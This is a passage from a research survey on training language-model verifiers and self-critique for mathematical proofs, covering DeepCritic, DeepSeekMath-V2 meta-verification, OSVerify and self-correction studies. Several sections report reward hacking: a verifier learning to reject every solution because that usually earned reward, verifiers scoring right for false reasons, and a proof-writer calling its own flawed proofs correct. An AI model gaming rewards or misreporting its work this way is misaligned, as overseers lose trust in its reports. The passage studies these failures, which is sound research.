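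Careful checking can be worth the computation when a system may decline to answer. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* compares a step-by-step verifier with a rule that accepts an answer only if eight attempts all agree on it. The two methods generate about the same number of tokens. Over three runs, the verifier accepted 105 answers, of which 92 (87.6%) were right. The unanimous votes were right on 29 of 35 (82.9%). The difference in accuracy is small for so few answers, and the verifier processed far more text.

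## Training models to check their own verifications

A prompt alone may not be enough to make a model critique its own verifications well. Researchers have tried two ways of training it to do so. One is to use training examples in which the verification contains a critique and a correction, so that the model learns to write both. The other is to reward a verifier for reporting only real faults.

### Fine-tuning on merged critiques

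Yang and colleagues noticed that language models often checked a solution by repeating its reasoning. The models redid the same calculation in the same way and accepted the result. To teach a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to check more thoroughly, the researchers had the much larger Qwen2.5-72B write example verifications. They used solutions from PRM800K, which has human labels for the steps, and produced each example as follows:

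1. Qwen2.5-72B reads the whole solution but critiques only one step, ending with a label of correct or incorrect.
2. It reads this first critique and writes 16 critiques of it. Each one either checks the step by another method or looks for flaws in the first critique, and ends with its own label for the step.
3. The researchers keep the second critiques whose label matches the human one and pick one of these at random. If any step has no match, they discard the whole solution.
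4. Qwen2.5-72B merges the first critique and the chosen one into a text that reads as a single train of thought.

The process repeats for each step up to the first wrong one, and the merged texts form one verification. The researchers worked step by step because Qwen2.5-72B wrote very brief critiques when it had to cover a whole solution at once.

They made about 4,500 verifications this way and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to reproduce them. They then trained the model on more solutions with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 1 if it identified the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, and 0 otherwise. One version trained on 40,700 solutions with human labels, and another trained on 14,200 solutions labeled automatically by sampling continuations of each step.

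### Selection by human label

Yang and colleagues counted how often the first critique in their fine-tuning data had the wrong label.

| Human label of the step | First critique right | First critique wrong, then corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22,968 | 738 |
| Incorrect | 3,535 | 565 |

The first critiques marked 3.1% of the sound steps as flawed (738 steps) and 13.8% of the flawed steps as sound (565 steps). The second critiques corrected all of these mistakes and didn't change any correct labels.

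The selection guarantees that the data shows a repair rate of 100% and a damage rate of zero, whatever the real rates are. Suppose a second critique has only a 10% chance of correcting a particular mistake. Among 16 independent attempts, at least one succeeds 81% of the time, and the data then includes a success and none of the failures. The selection also hides damage. If 15 of the 16 critiques overturn a right label, the data includes only the one that left it alone. To measure the real rates, the researchers would have to count the labels from all 16 critiques for every step, including steps in the discarded solutions.

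The data is also unbalanced. Each verification stops at the first wrong step, so the 4,100 flawed steps come from 4,100 different solutions, about nine in ten of the total. A model trained on this data could learn to reject too often, and F1 alone might not show it.

### DeepCritic's results

Yang and colleagues tested the models on the four parts of ProcessBench and on two other sets of labelled solutions. The table gives averages over all six.

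| Model | Accuracy on flawed solutions | Accuracy on correct solutions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 21.9% | 83.9% | 34.1 |
| After fine-tuning | 40.6% | 82.3% | 54.1 |
| After reinforcement learning with human labels | 56.9% | 81.9% | 67.1 |

The model became far better at finding errors and lost only two points on correct solutions, so most of the gain in F1 reflects better judgment. But it became harsher on olympiad problems, where its accuracy on correct solutions fell from 86.4% to 72.9% on OlympiadBench and from 80.9% to 71.0% on Omni-MATH.

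After fine-tuning, the small model scored about as well as Qwen2.5-72B (F1 of 54.6), the model that wrote its training examples. Reinforcement learning then raised its score well above that. The version trained with automatic labels reached 63.5, so human labels were not essential at this stage, although the fine-tuning data still depended on them. Voting among eight verifications added a few more points.

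It is unclear how much the second critique contributed, because the fine-tuning data also benefited from a larger model, separate attention to each step and selection by human label. There appears to be no ablation that isolates the second critique, such as training on the same number of first critiques with correct labels. Most of the data for that ablation was available, because the 1,303 wrong first critiques can have affected at most 1,303 solutions, which leaves about 3,200 where every first critique was correct.

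The scores also do not measure how self-correction changes the model's verdicts. At test time, the trained model writes a single verification, in which it may question and correct itself. Nobody compared its judgment of a step before and after such a correction.

Yang and colleagues tested the critiques by having Qwen2.5-72B revise any solution that a critic rejected. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 77.0% to 82.0% with the trained 7-billion-parameter model as critic, but fell to 76.2% with the untrained model. A small critic can therefore help a model ten times its size, though part of the benefit may come from being told which solutions to retry.

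### Training with and without the right labels

*ScalePRM* uses much of the same procedure but without human labels. In DeepCritic's data, the human label determines whether a second critique is kept. In *ScalePRM*, the model has to judge the critique itself during the merge, and if it accepts a bad one, the mistake goes into the training data. Because it doesn't need labels, the method works on any solution, and it produced about 63,000 examples, compared with DeepCritic's 4,500. The lack of labels may help explain why meta-critique gave only a small gain over single-pass data in *ScalePRM*, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

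Researchers can also show a model the right answer while it writes a critique, which makes a second critique less necessary. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave a small model a solution and a reference solution. The model had to explain step by step why the solution was right or wrong without mentioning the reference. The researchers kept only the critiques with correct verdicts and used them for fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning.

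In testing, the trained verifiers chose among 16 solutions to each problem. Each verifier wrote 16 critiques per solution, or 256 per problem, and solutions it judged favourably counted for more in a vote.

| Method of choosing an answer | 1.5-billion-parameter models | 7-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without a verifier | 55.7% | 61.8% |
| Verifier after fine-tuning | 55.5% | 62.2% |
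| Verifier after reinforcement learning | 58.2% | 63.0% |

Fine-tuning on critiques barely helped with this task until reinforcement learning followed, but reinforcement learning also worked poorly on a model that had not first learned to write critiques. This suggests that the merged critiques in *DeepCritic* may have mattered partly because they prepared the model for reinforcement learning.

*Critique to Verify* also reports that when most of the solutions in reinforcement learning were wrong, the verifier learned to reject every solution, since that earned the reward most of the time. Using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions prevented this.

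### Right labels with false explanations

Rewarding a model for the right label does not ensure that its explanation is true. Yang and colleagues illustrate DeepCritic's careful checking with an example that shows this problem. The task is to find the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution calls the first integer x, writes the sum as 4x + 12 = y², and claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The trained model rejects this step on the grounds that y only has to be even. But the step is correct, because x is even, so x + 3 is odd and y must be twice an odd number.

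The claim is true. If y = 2k, then x = k² − 3. Since x is even, k must be odd, so y − 2 = 2(k − 1) and y + 2 = 2(k + 1) are both divisible by 4. For example, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, so y is 6, and y − 2 and y + 2 are 4 and 8. A strict marker could reject the step because the solution doesn't justify the claim, but the model's reason for rejecting it is false because it doesn't take into account that x is even.

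Results from *AdvancedMathBench* suggest that such cases are common. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but when Kong and colleagues also required its explanation to agree with the experts' annotations, the figure fell to 55.1%. So about a quarter of its correct rejections came with an inadequate explanation.

### Rewarding a verifier for real faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to solve this problem for a verifier of whole proofs. The verifier describes any faults it finds and then gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a proof with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. Experts scored a set of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier initially trained with the reward

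R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's. R_format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a proof fails because it divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the expert scores it 0. A verifier could miss this error, object to a sound induction instead, and still receive the full reward for scoring the proof 0, because a score for the whole proof doesn't depend on where the verifier thinks the error is. DeepCritic's reward makes this less likely because the model has to identify the right step.

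Shao and colleagues' solution is meta-verification, which checks whether the faults a verification claims are real and justify its score. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to give similar ratings. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it reports are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if the faults are real but it describes something inaccurately or gives a score that doesn't fit them. Otherwise it gets 1. This rating, R_meta, becomes part of the verifier's reward:

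R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The table shows the reward for a proof with a fatal flaw, assuming that the format is right and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| What the verifier does | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the flaw and gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the flaw, invents another and gives 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only invents a flaw and gives 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds nothing and gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

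The last row shows a deliberate limit of meta-verification. Its rules allow an analysis that finds no faults to get full marks even if the proof is plainly wrong. The score reward covers that case, but only for proofs that already have a correct score. Meta-verification alone can remove false alarms but cannot find missed errors, while the critique in meta-critique has to do both.

With the new reward, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while its scores were as accurate as before. The improvement in the analyses is somewhat uncertain, because the meta-verifier that gave the ratings also provided the reward. The verifier may partly have learned to get higher ratings without writing better analyses. Expert ratings of the analyses before and after training would settle this, but Shao and colleagues do not report any.

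### Models that judge their own proofs

Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification to train a model that writes proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded both parts of the response:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the self-evaluation, which depends on how close the model's own score is to the verifier's and on whether the faults it reports are real. A model that writes a fatally flawed proof receives 0.24 if it reports the flaw and 0 if it calls the proof correct. A correct proof with an accurate evaluation receives 1.

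After this training, the model could improve its proofs by repeatedly evaluating and revising them. In a much larger search, it started with 64 proofs of each problem, verified each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. These results show that the whole system works, but they don't isolate the effect of meta-verification.

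Meta-verification also replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several independent analyses, and several meta-verifications checked each analysis that reported a fault. An analysis counted as valid if most of its meta-verifications agreed with it. If enough valid analyses gave the lowest score, that score became the proof's label. If no reported fault was confirmed, the label was 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This method uses several parallel analyses to find errors and meta-verification to remove false alarms, whereas meta-critique relies on one critique for both.

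### The Nemotron recipe

By September 2026, a team at NVIDIA was using meta-verification only to make training data. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained two specialised versions of the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. They fine-tuned one on 414,890 examples written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, including about 236,000 verifications and 52,000 meta-verifications, along with proofs and revisions of proofs. They trained the other to write proofs by reinforcement learning, with a reward that largely followed the one in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They removed the self-evaluation part of that reward, so it depended only on the quality of the proof.

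When the system solves a problem, each of the two versions writes eight independent verifications of a proof but performs no meta-verification. The system accepts the proof only if all 16 verifications give it full marks. Otherwise, it uses the verifications to revise its best proofs and tries again. The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold medal threshold.

Moshkov and colleagues compared the verifiers on 300 proofs, with a panel of three other language models deciding which were correct.

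| Verifier | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |

The fine-tuned version, trained partly on meta-verifications, accepted the fewest wrong proofs of the three but also rejected the most correct ones. If learning to check for invented faults had been the main influence, it should have rejected fewer correct proofs. But meta-verifications made up only an eighth of its training data, and Moshkov and colleagues did not train a version without them. The test set also contained many difficult proofs, so the rates would differ on a random sample.

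Rejecting four out of five correct proofs would be unacceptable in an ordinary verifier, but it does less harm in this system because a rejected proof can stay in the pool for revision, while accepting a wrong proof ends the search for that problem. The best trade-off between missed errors and false alarms therefore depends on how a system uses the verdict. A system that discards every rejected solution would need a more lenient verifier.

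### Training against expert annotations

Meta-verification is easier when the meta-verifier can compare a verification with an expert's account of the errors. Kong and colleagues used this approach to train the verifier that scores proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*. Experts read whole proofs and marked the first fatal error and any smaller ones. The meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, then compared each verification with the expert's annotation, considering the verdict, the errors found and the quality of the explanation. Its ratings agreed with experts' 96.7% of the time. Unlike the meta-verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, it can penalise missed errors directly, but it works only on annotated proofs.

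Kong and colleagues started with Intern-S2-Preview-35B and about 2,000 expert annotations, then changed the training one part at a time. The table shows the results on 94 held-out proofs, scored only on whether the verdict was right.

| Version of the verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
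| Reward for the verdict and explanation | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More annotated proofs added | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Eight verifications that must all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

This is the most direct test of whether rewarding good explanations also improves verdicts. Rewarding explanations raised F1 by 2.6 points over rewarding the verdict alone. Accuracy rose on both valid and invalid proofs, so the verifier did not simply become stricter. However, the test set is small. The gain of 4.8 percentage points in rejecting invalid proofs amounts to fewer than five proofs, so it could be chance.

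The balance of the training data mattered more. The extra annotated proofs were mostly invalid, and training on them made the verifier reject many more valid proofs. Kong and colleagues then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, which gave them about 1,200 valid examples. Adding these raised F1 by 12.7 points. Even before the rule requiring eight acceptances was applied, the verifier had an F1 of 79.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5 on the same proofs.

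### Checking explanations by rule

A verifier can exploit weaknesses in a meta-verifier that is itself a language model. To avoid this, the verifier can give part of its explanation in a form that a program can check. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, tried this with images. Their verifier judges whether an image matches a description and, if not, draws a box around the mistake. A program compares the box with the correct one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The researchers also trained versions that described the mistake in words, with a language model judging the descriptions.

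| Model | Before training | Trained with boxes | Trained with written explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier-7B | 65.0% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 67.0% |

The two kinds of explanation worked equally well on this visual verification benchmark, and the gains were small. The boxes made each training step about a fifth faster. In mathematics, the closest equivalent is the number of the first wrong step, which DeepCritic's reward already checks. A step number is a weaker check, however, because it doesn't identify what is wrong with the step.

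Zhang and colleagues also tested how to combine the rewards. If a verifier earns credit for its explanation only when its verdict is right, as in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, it rarely gets feedback on its explanations while it is weak. They found that this joint reward did little to improve the accuracy of verdicts, and that treating the verdict and the explanation as separate training tasks worked better. This may be one reason the scores in *DeepSeekMath-V2* became no more accurate. But Kong and colleagues got a small improvement with a single rating for the whole verification, so separate rewards may not always be necessary.

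### Checking each claimed error at inference

The clearest gains in the verdicts themselves come from a system that uses a separate check at inference time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, *OSVerify*, which has two stages. The first looks for as many possible errors as it can by reading the whole solution, then repeatedly splitting it into smaller parts and examining each one. The second, the validator, takes one claimed error at a time and decides whether it is unfounded, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects the solution if the validator confirms any serious error with enough confidence.

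The validator has to be very reliable because the first stage produces so many claims. Suppose the first stage produces 30 unfounded claims about a correct solution, and the validator has a 2% chance of wrongly confirming each one. If these mistakes are independent, the system has a 45% chance of rejecting the solution.

Judging a specific claim seems easier than judging a whole solution. Nie and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b do both on a benchmark of research-level problems and measured how well its confidence separated positive cases from negative ones. It scored 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for claimed errors (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This supports the idea that a second look should be better at removing false alarms than at finding missed errors.

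The researchers also trained the validator by reinforcement learning. They counted any error it claimed in a valid solution as false. For invalid solutions, an untrained validator with access to the reference answer judged each claimed error five times. The researchers counted the error as real if at least three judgments confirmed it and discarded the claim otherwise.

The table gives the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected when limited to rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. All methods used gpt-oss-120b.

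| Benchmark | One judgment | Voting | *OSVerify* | *OSVerify* with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 0% | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 54.4% | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 0% | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

A single judgment scores 0% when it rejects too many valid solutions to meet the limit, since the only alternative is to accept everything. With voting, the researchers could adjust how many votes a rejection required, but collecting more votes eventually stopped helping. *OSVerify* did better on all three benchmarks. On average, it left people with 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than voting did, or 57% fewer with the trained validator.

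Most of this improvement came without any training. Training helped a great deal on Putnam100, slightly on FirstProof-Eval and not at all on Hard2Verify. The comparison with voting combines two changes, a wider search for errors and a separate check of each one, so it does not show how much the check alone adds. The researchers also set the 5% limit using the test solutions, but anyone using the system on new problems would have to estimate the right threshold from a sample.

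The system has also found mistakes in each of 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. As the verifier for another AI system, it helped resolve three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, a major area of modern mathematics. Experts confirmed the proofs.

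## Errors that self-critique fails to find

When a model critiques its own verification, it often agrees with the verification even if that verification missed an error. The model may not know enough to see the error. It may also be biased towards what it has already written, or restate the reasoning fluently without checking it. Early experiments showed that models often failed to correct themselves, but the experiments did not separate these causes.

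### Early experiments on self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models could improve their answers without outside information. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. Huang and colleagues tested the procedure with and without this stopping rule on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and commonsense questions (CommonSenseQA).

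| Model and benchmark | First answer | After two unaided rounds | Stopping when the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

When asked to review its answers on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the review request with GPT-4-Turbo, and none raised its accuracy above that of its first answers.

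They also found that some reported gains from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. In a task where models had to write text using a set of given words, the review prompt was more informative than the first prompt. With a better first prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. Meta-critique is open to a similar objection, because its critique prompt lists common faults that the first prompt could have warned about.

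Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on puzzles whose solutions a program can check exactly. GPT-4 had to make 24 from four numbers, colour a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, or plan how to stack blocks, either in plain terms (Blocksworld) or with the vocabulary disguised (Mystery Blocksworld). It proposed a solution, checked it in a separate call and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a program did the checking. The table shows how many of 100 problems GPT-4 solved.

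| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 checks | Program reports right or wrong | Program also names the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld. Rejecting correct solutions was a bigger problem than missing errors. GPT-4 rejected more than 95% of correct solutions in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, but accepted at most 19% of wrong ones in any task. The experiment is therefore better evidence that unreliable verdicts ruin a revision loop than that models can't detect their own errors.

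### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models often correct their own reasoning before they give a first answer, which has overturned the broad conclusion that language models cannot do this. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. This is a crude measure, since a model can write "let me check" without checking anything.

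The narrower conclusion that a separate review with no new information adds little has held up better. Lu and colleagues measured what they call verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers it accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from verifying their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models have already caught the errors they can find while solving the problem.

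### Missing knowledge

If a verifier wrongly believes that a theorem applies, a second call to the same model will probably start from the same belief. This fits the results for 21 of the models Lu and colleagues tested. Better problem solvers accepted a larger share of wrong answers when the answers came from themselves or closely related models, but a slightly smaller share when they came from other model families. A strong solver's remaining errors are probably those that its own reasoning cannot detect.

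*ScalePRM* used Qwen2.5 as the solver and Qwen3 as the verifier, which Lu and colleagues would count as different families. The first verification therefore had some of the benefit of a different model, but the critique did not, because the verifier was critiquing its own work.

Models are much better at recovering from errors that someone else has inserted. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning and let the models continue. On grade-school problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, even though they never corrected the mistake in their written reasoning. In one case the written reasoning ended with $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. The models also recovered on newly written problems, so they had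 not just memorised the answers.

Models that could recover from errors inserted into their reasoning rarely recovered from their own. Based on figures from Phan and colleagues, a wrong train of thought led to a right answer in at most 11% of cases, and in none for some combinations of model and benchmark. They interpret this as a failure to use an ability the models have. Another explanation is that inserted errors are easy to see, while a model's own errors are ones it missed in its best attempt at the problem. Tests with inserted errors may therefore make self-critique look more effective than it is.

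However, a judge can answer a question correctly and still accept a wrong answer from another model. Lin and colleagues looked separately at the questions their judges had answered correctly. Even on these, strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only around 60% on other models' wrong responses to MMLU-Pro questions.

### Anchoring on the first verification

An example from Phan and colleagues shows how a wrong answer already in the text can influence a model's check. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters had to find the mistake in a calculation that gave 7 + 2 − 4 × (−5) as 30 instead of 29. It rewrote the expression as 7 + 2 + 20 and got 30. When it double-checked, it simplified this to 9 + 20 and got 30 again. The model solves 94% of the competition problems in MATH500, so it can probably add 9 and 20.

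Phan and colleagues got language models to detect a few of the errors they normally miss by altering the models' internal activations. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations when it recovered from an inserted error and when it had nothing to correct, then added that difference to its activations as it worked. On ProcessBench, this increased the detection of flawed solutions by about 5% for all four models. On another set of flawed reasoning, Qwen3-4B's detection rate rose from 52% to 56%. Part of the gain may come from harsher judging, since Qwen3-4B also accepted fewer correct solutions after the change.

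A model may also be less likely to correct an error in its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same wrong solution either at the start of the model's reply or in the user's message, then measured how often the model reached the right answer. The difference gives what Tsui calls the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

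A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often able to correct the error but did not do so without a prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains almost no text that corrects itself, and training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that often included self-corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

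This form of anchoring should affect meta-critique less, because the critique is a new call that explicitly asks the model to look for faults, and the first verification is part of the prompt, much like the user's error in Tsui's experiment. But presenting a model's own work as someone else's may not help much. When Tsui showed models errors they had actually made and attributed them to a user, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. Those corrections show that the models had missed some errors because of anchoring or inattention. The rest may reflect missing knowledge, although the models might have caught more if the prompt had asked for a step-by-step check.

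Nobody appears to have measured how strongly a first verification influences the critique that follows. A simple test would give the critic the same flawed solution with a verification that accepts it, with one that rejects it, and with none, and compare how often the critic reports the error.

### Fluent endorsement without checking

A critique can look careful without testing anything. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same solutions without seeing the correct answers. If a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini revised it once after reading the critique.

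| Reviewer | Wrong solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | Right answers after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (self-review) | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52 |

Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly everything it reviewed. In one review of a wrong solution, it reported no problems, repeated the solution's equation and area for the circle, and endorsed the final answer of 6, although the correct answer was 133. Its reviews doubled the number of tokens used and changed none of the 100 final answers. In meta-critique, such an endorsement would count as confirmation, and the merge would keep every label.

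Tanveer chose the example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such reviews are. The setup may also have encouraged them. To stay within a provider's limits, Tanveer showed reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they couldn't check the earlier steps of long ones. With a longer prompt, Llama mostly returned empty text.

Llama could solve almost none of these problems itself, so its reviews suffer from both missing knowledge and a lack of checking. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives clearer evidence that the two are separate. In two of its five pairings of models, the share of cases in which judges checked the proposed solution fell by tens of percentage points when they could also read a critic's argument. Missing knowledge cannot explain the drop, because the same judges checked more often without a critic.

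### Why models do not learn to catch their own errors

Using correct final answers to train a verifier has the same weakness as using scores for whole proofs. The verifier can earn the full reward without finding the real flaw, so it gets no direct feedback on where a solution goes wrong.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, get this feedback from reference solutions. One model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the problem, an attempted solution and a reference solution, so it can look for the place where the attempt goes wrong. The student sees only the problem and the attempt, and learns to write the verification that the teacher would write. The training minimises

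L = L_match + λ × L_verdict

L_match measures how much the student's next-token probabilities differ from the teacher's on verifications the student writes. L_verdict is a reinforcement learning loss with a reward for correct verdicts, and λ sets its weight. After training, the student works without a reference.

Wu and Raghunathan tested the verifier in a loop in which Qwen3-8B solved a problem, read the verification and revised its solution, for up to 20 rounds. On mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B normally solved in less than a fifth of its attempts, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On the hardest problems, which it had failed in all 32 attempts, accuracy reached 5.5%, up to twice the result with the untrained verifier. The gains were larger on science questions:

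| Verifier | Hard science questions | Hardest science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 1.5% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 2.1% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 21.0% |

Other kinds of training worked less well on the mathematics problems. Rewarding only correct verdicts helped slightly. Fine-tuning the student on text written by the teacher gave no gain, perhaps because the student then had to continue its own text, which differed from the examples. Wu and Raghunathan also tried the approach of *DeepSeekMath-V2*, in which another model rates the verifier's feedback, but it had little effect. This was a weak test because they did not have the original meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 for the ratings instead.

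The untrained verifier's scores for the solver's solutions rose from round to round, but the solutions were no more likely to be correct. When the trained verifier accepted the same share of solutions as the untrained one, about three to five times as many of the accepted solutions were correct.

The improvement came from better written feedback as well as better verdicts. In another test, Wu and Raghunathan replaced all verdicts with the correct ones and varied only the written feedback. On the hard mathematics problems, feedback from the untrained model added 5.2 points over just stating that the solution seemed wrong, and feedback from the trained model added another 3.2.

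All these accuracy figures are for revised solutions, not revised verdicts, and the trained verifier writes a single verification without critiquing it. The experiment is still evidence about why errors go unnoticed. The teacher is the same model as the student, so a reference solution must supply much of what the model needs to find the error. The student then improves without a reference, which suggests that it could have found some of these errors from the start with a better way of looking for them.

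### A different or stronger critic

Using another model as critic addresses shared blind spots most directly. In Tanveer's experiment, reviews by gpt-oss-20b raised the number of right answers from 52 to 64 without turning any right answers wrong. Self-review raised it to 58, but that gain could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two reviewers.

But gpt-oss-20b rejected only 27 of the 48 wrong solutions, while Gemini rejected 41 of its own. Applying the F1 used for verifiers to these counts gives 74.1 for self-review and 71.5 for gpt-oss-20b. Its advantage was that it hardly ever rejected a correct solution, whereas Gemini often invented faults. The detection rate for gpt-oss-20b may be an underestimate, because 16% of its reviews hit a length limit and Tanveer counted them as acceptances.

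In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, an outside critic helped judges reject wrong solutions. The judges were weaker than the models that wrote the solutions and critiques. In three of the five pairings, judges with a critic accepted wrong solutions at a rate 7 to 10 percentage points lower than judges that read only the solver's arguments. The average of their F1 scores for right and wrong solutions was 14 to 16 points higher. The other two pairings showed no significant change.

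The critic helped when two conditions were both met: it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested its claims instead of summarising them. These conditions are only a plausible hypothesis, because there were just five pairings. Further rounds of argument after one good critique made no measurable difference.

A stronger critic cannot make up for missing information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three models judge whether claims were faithful to a source text. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Showing the judges the source raised their balanced accuracy from 56.5–58.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance, to 77.5–79.5%. A verifier in mathematics normally has the whole problem, but it may lack a definition or an earlier result that the solution depends on.

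### Solving the problem first

A critic could avoid anchoring by solving the problem before it reads the first verification. In the closest test, Lin and colleagues had judges use their own answers as references, which helped only the better problem solvers. Those judges had no earlier verification to read, so the test does not measure how much solving first reduces anchoring.

Having the critic solve the problem first does little to catch errors caused by missing knowledge, since a critic that repeats the solver's mistake will confirm the wrong answer. When a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step, the critic's answer will match it, so the critic still has to do most of the checking.

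### Tools that recompute

A program is not influenced by the content of a verification, and it cannot approve a calculation without doing it. In the experiments by Stechly and colleagues, exact checking by programs raised the number of solved problems in all four tasks, by a factor of up to seven in the Game of 24. The programs' explanations mattered much less than their verdicts. Naming the first error helped considerably only in Blocksworld. When GPT-4 received no feedback and had up to 25 attempts to produce a solution the program accepted, it solved 42 problems in the Game of 24, 44 in graph colouring, 72 in Blocksworld and 14 in Mystery Blocksworld.

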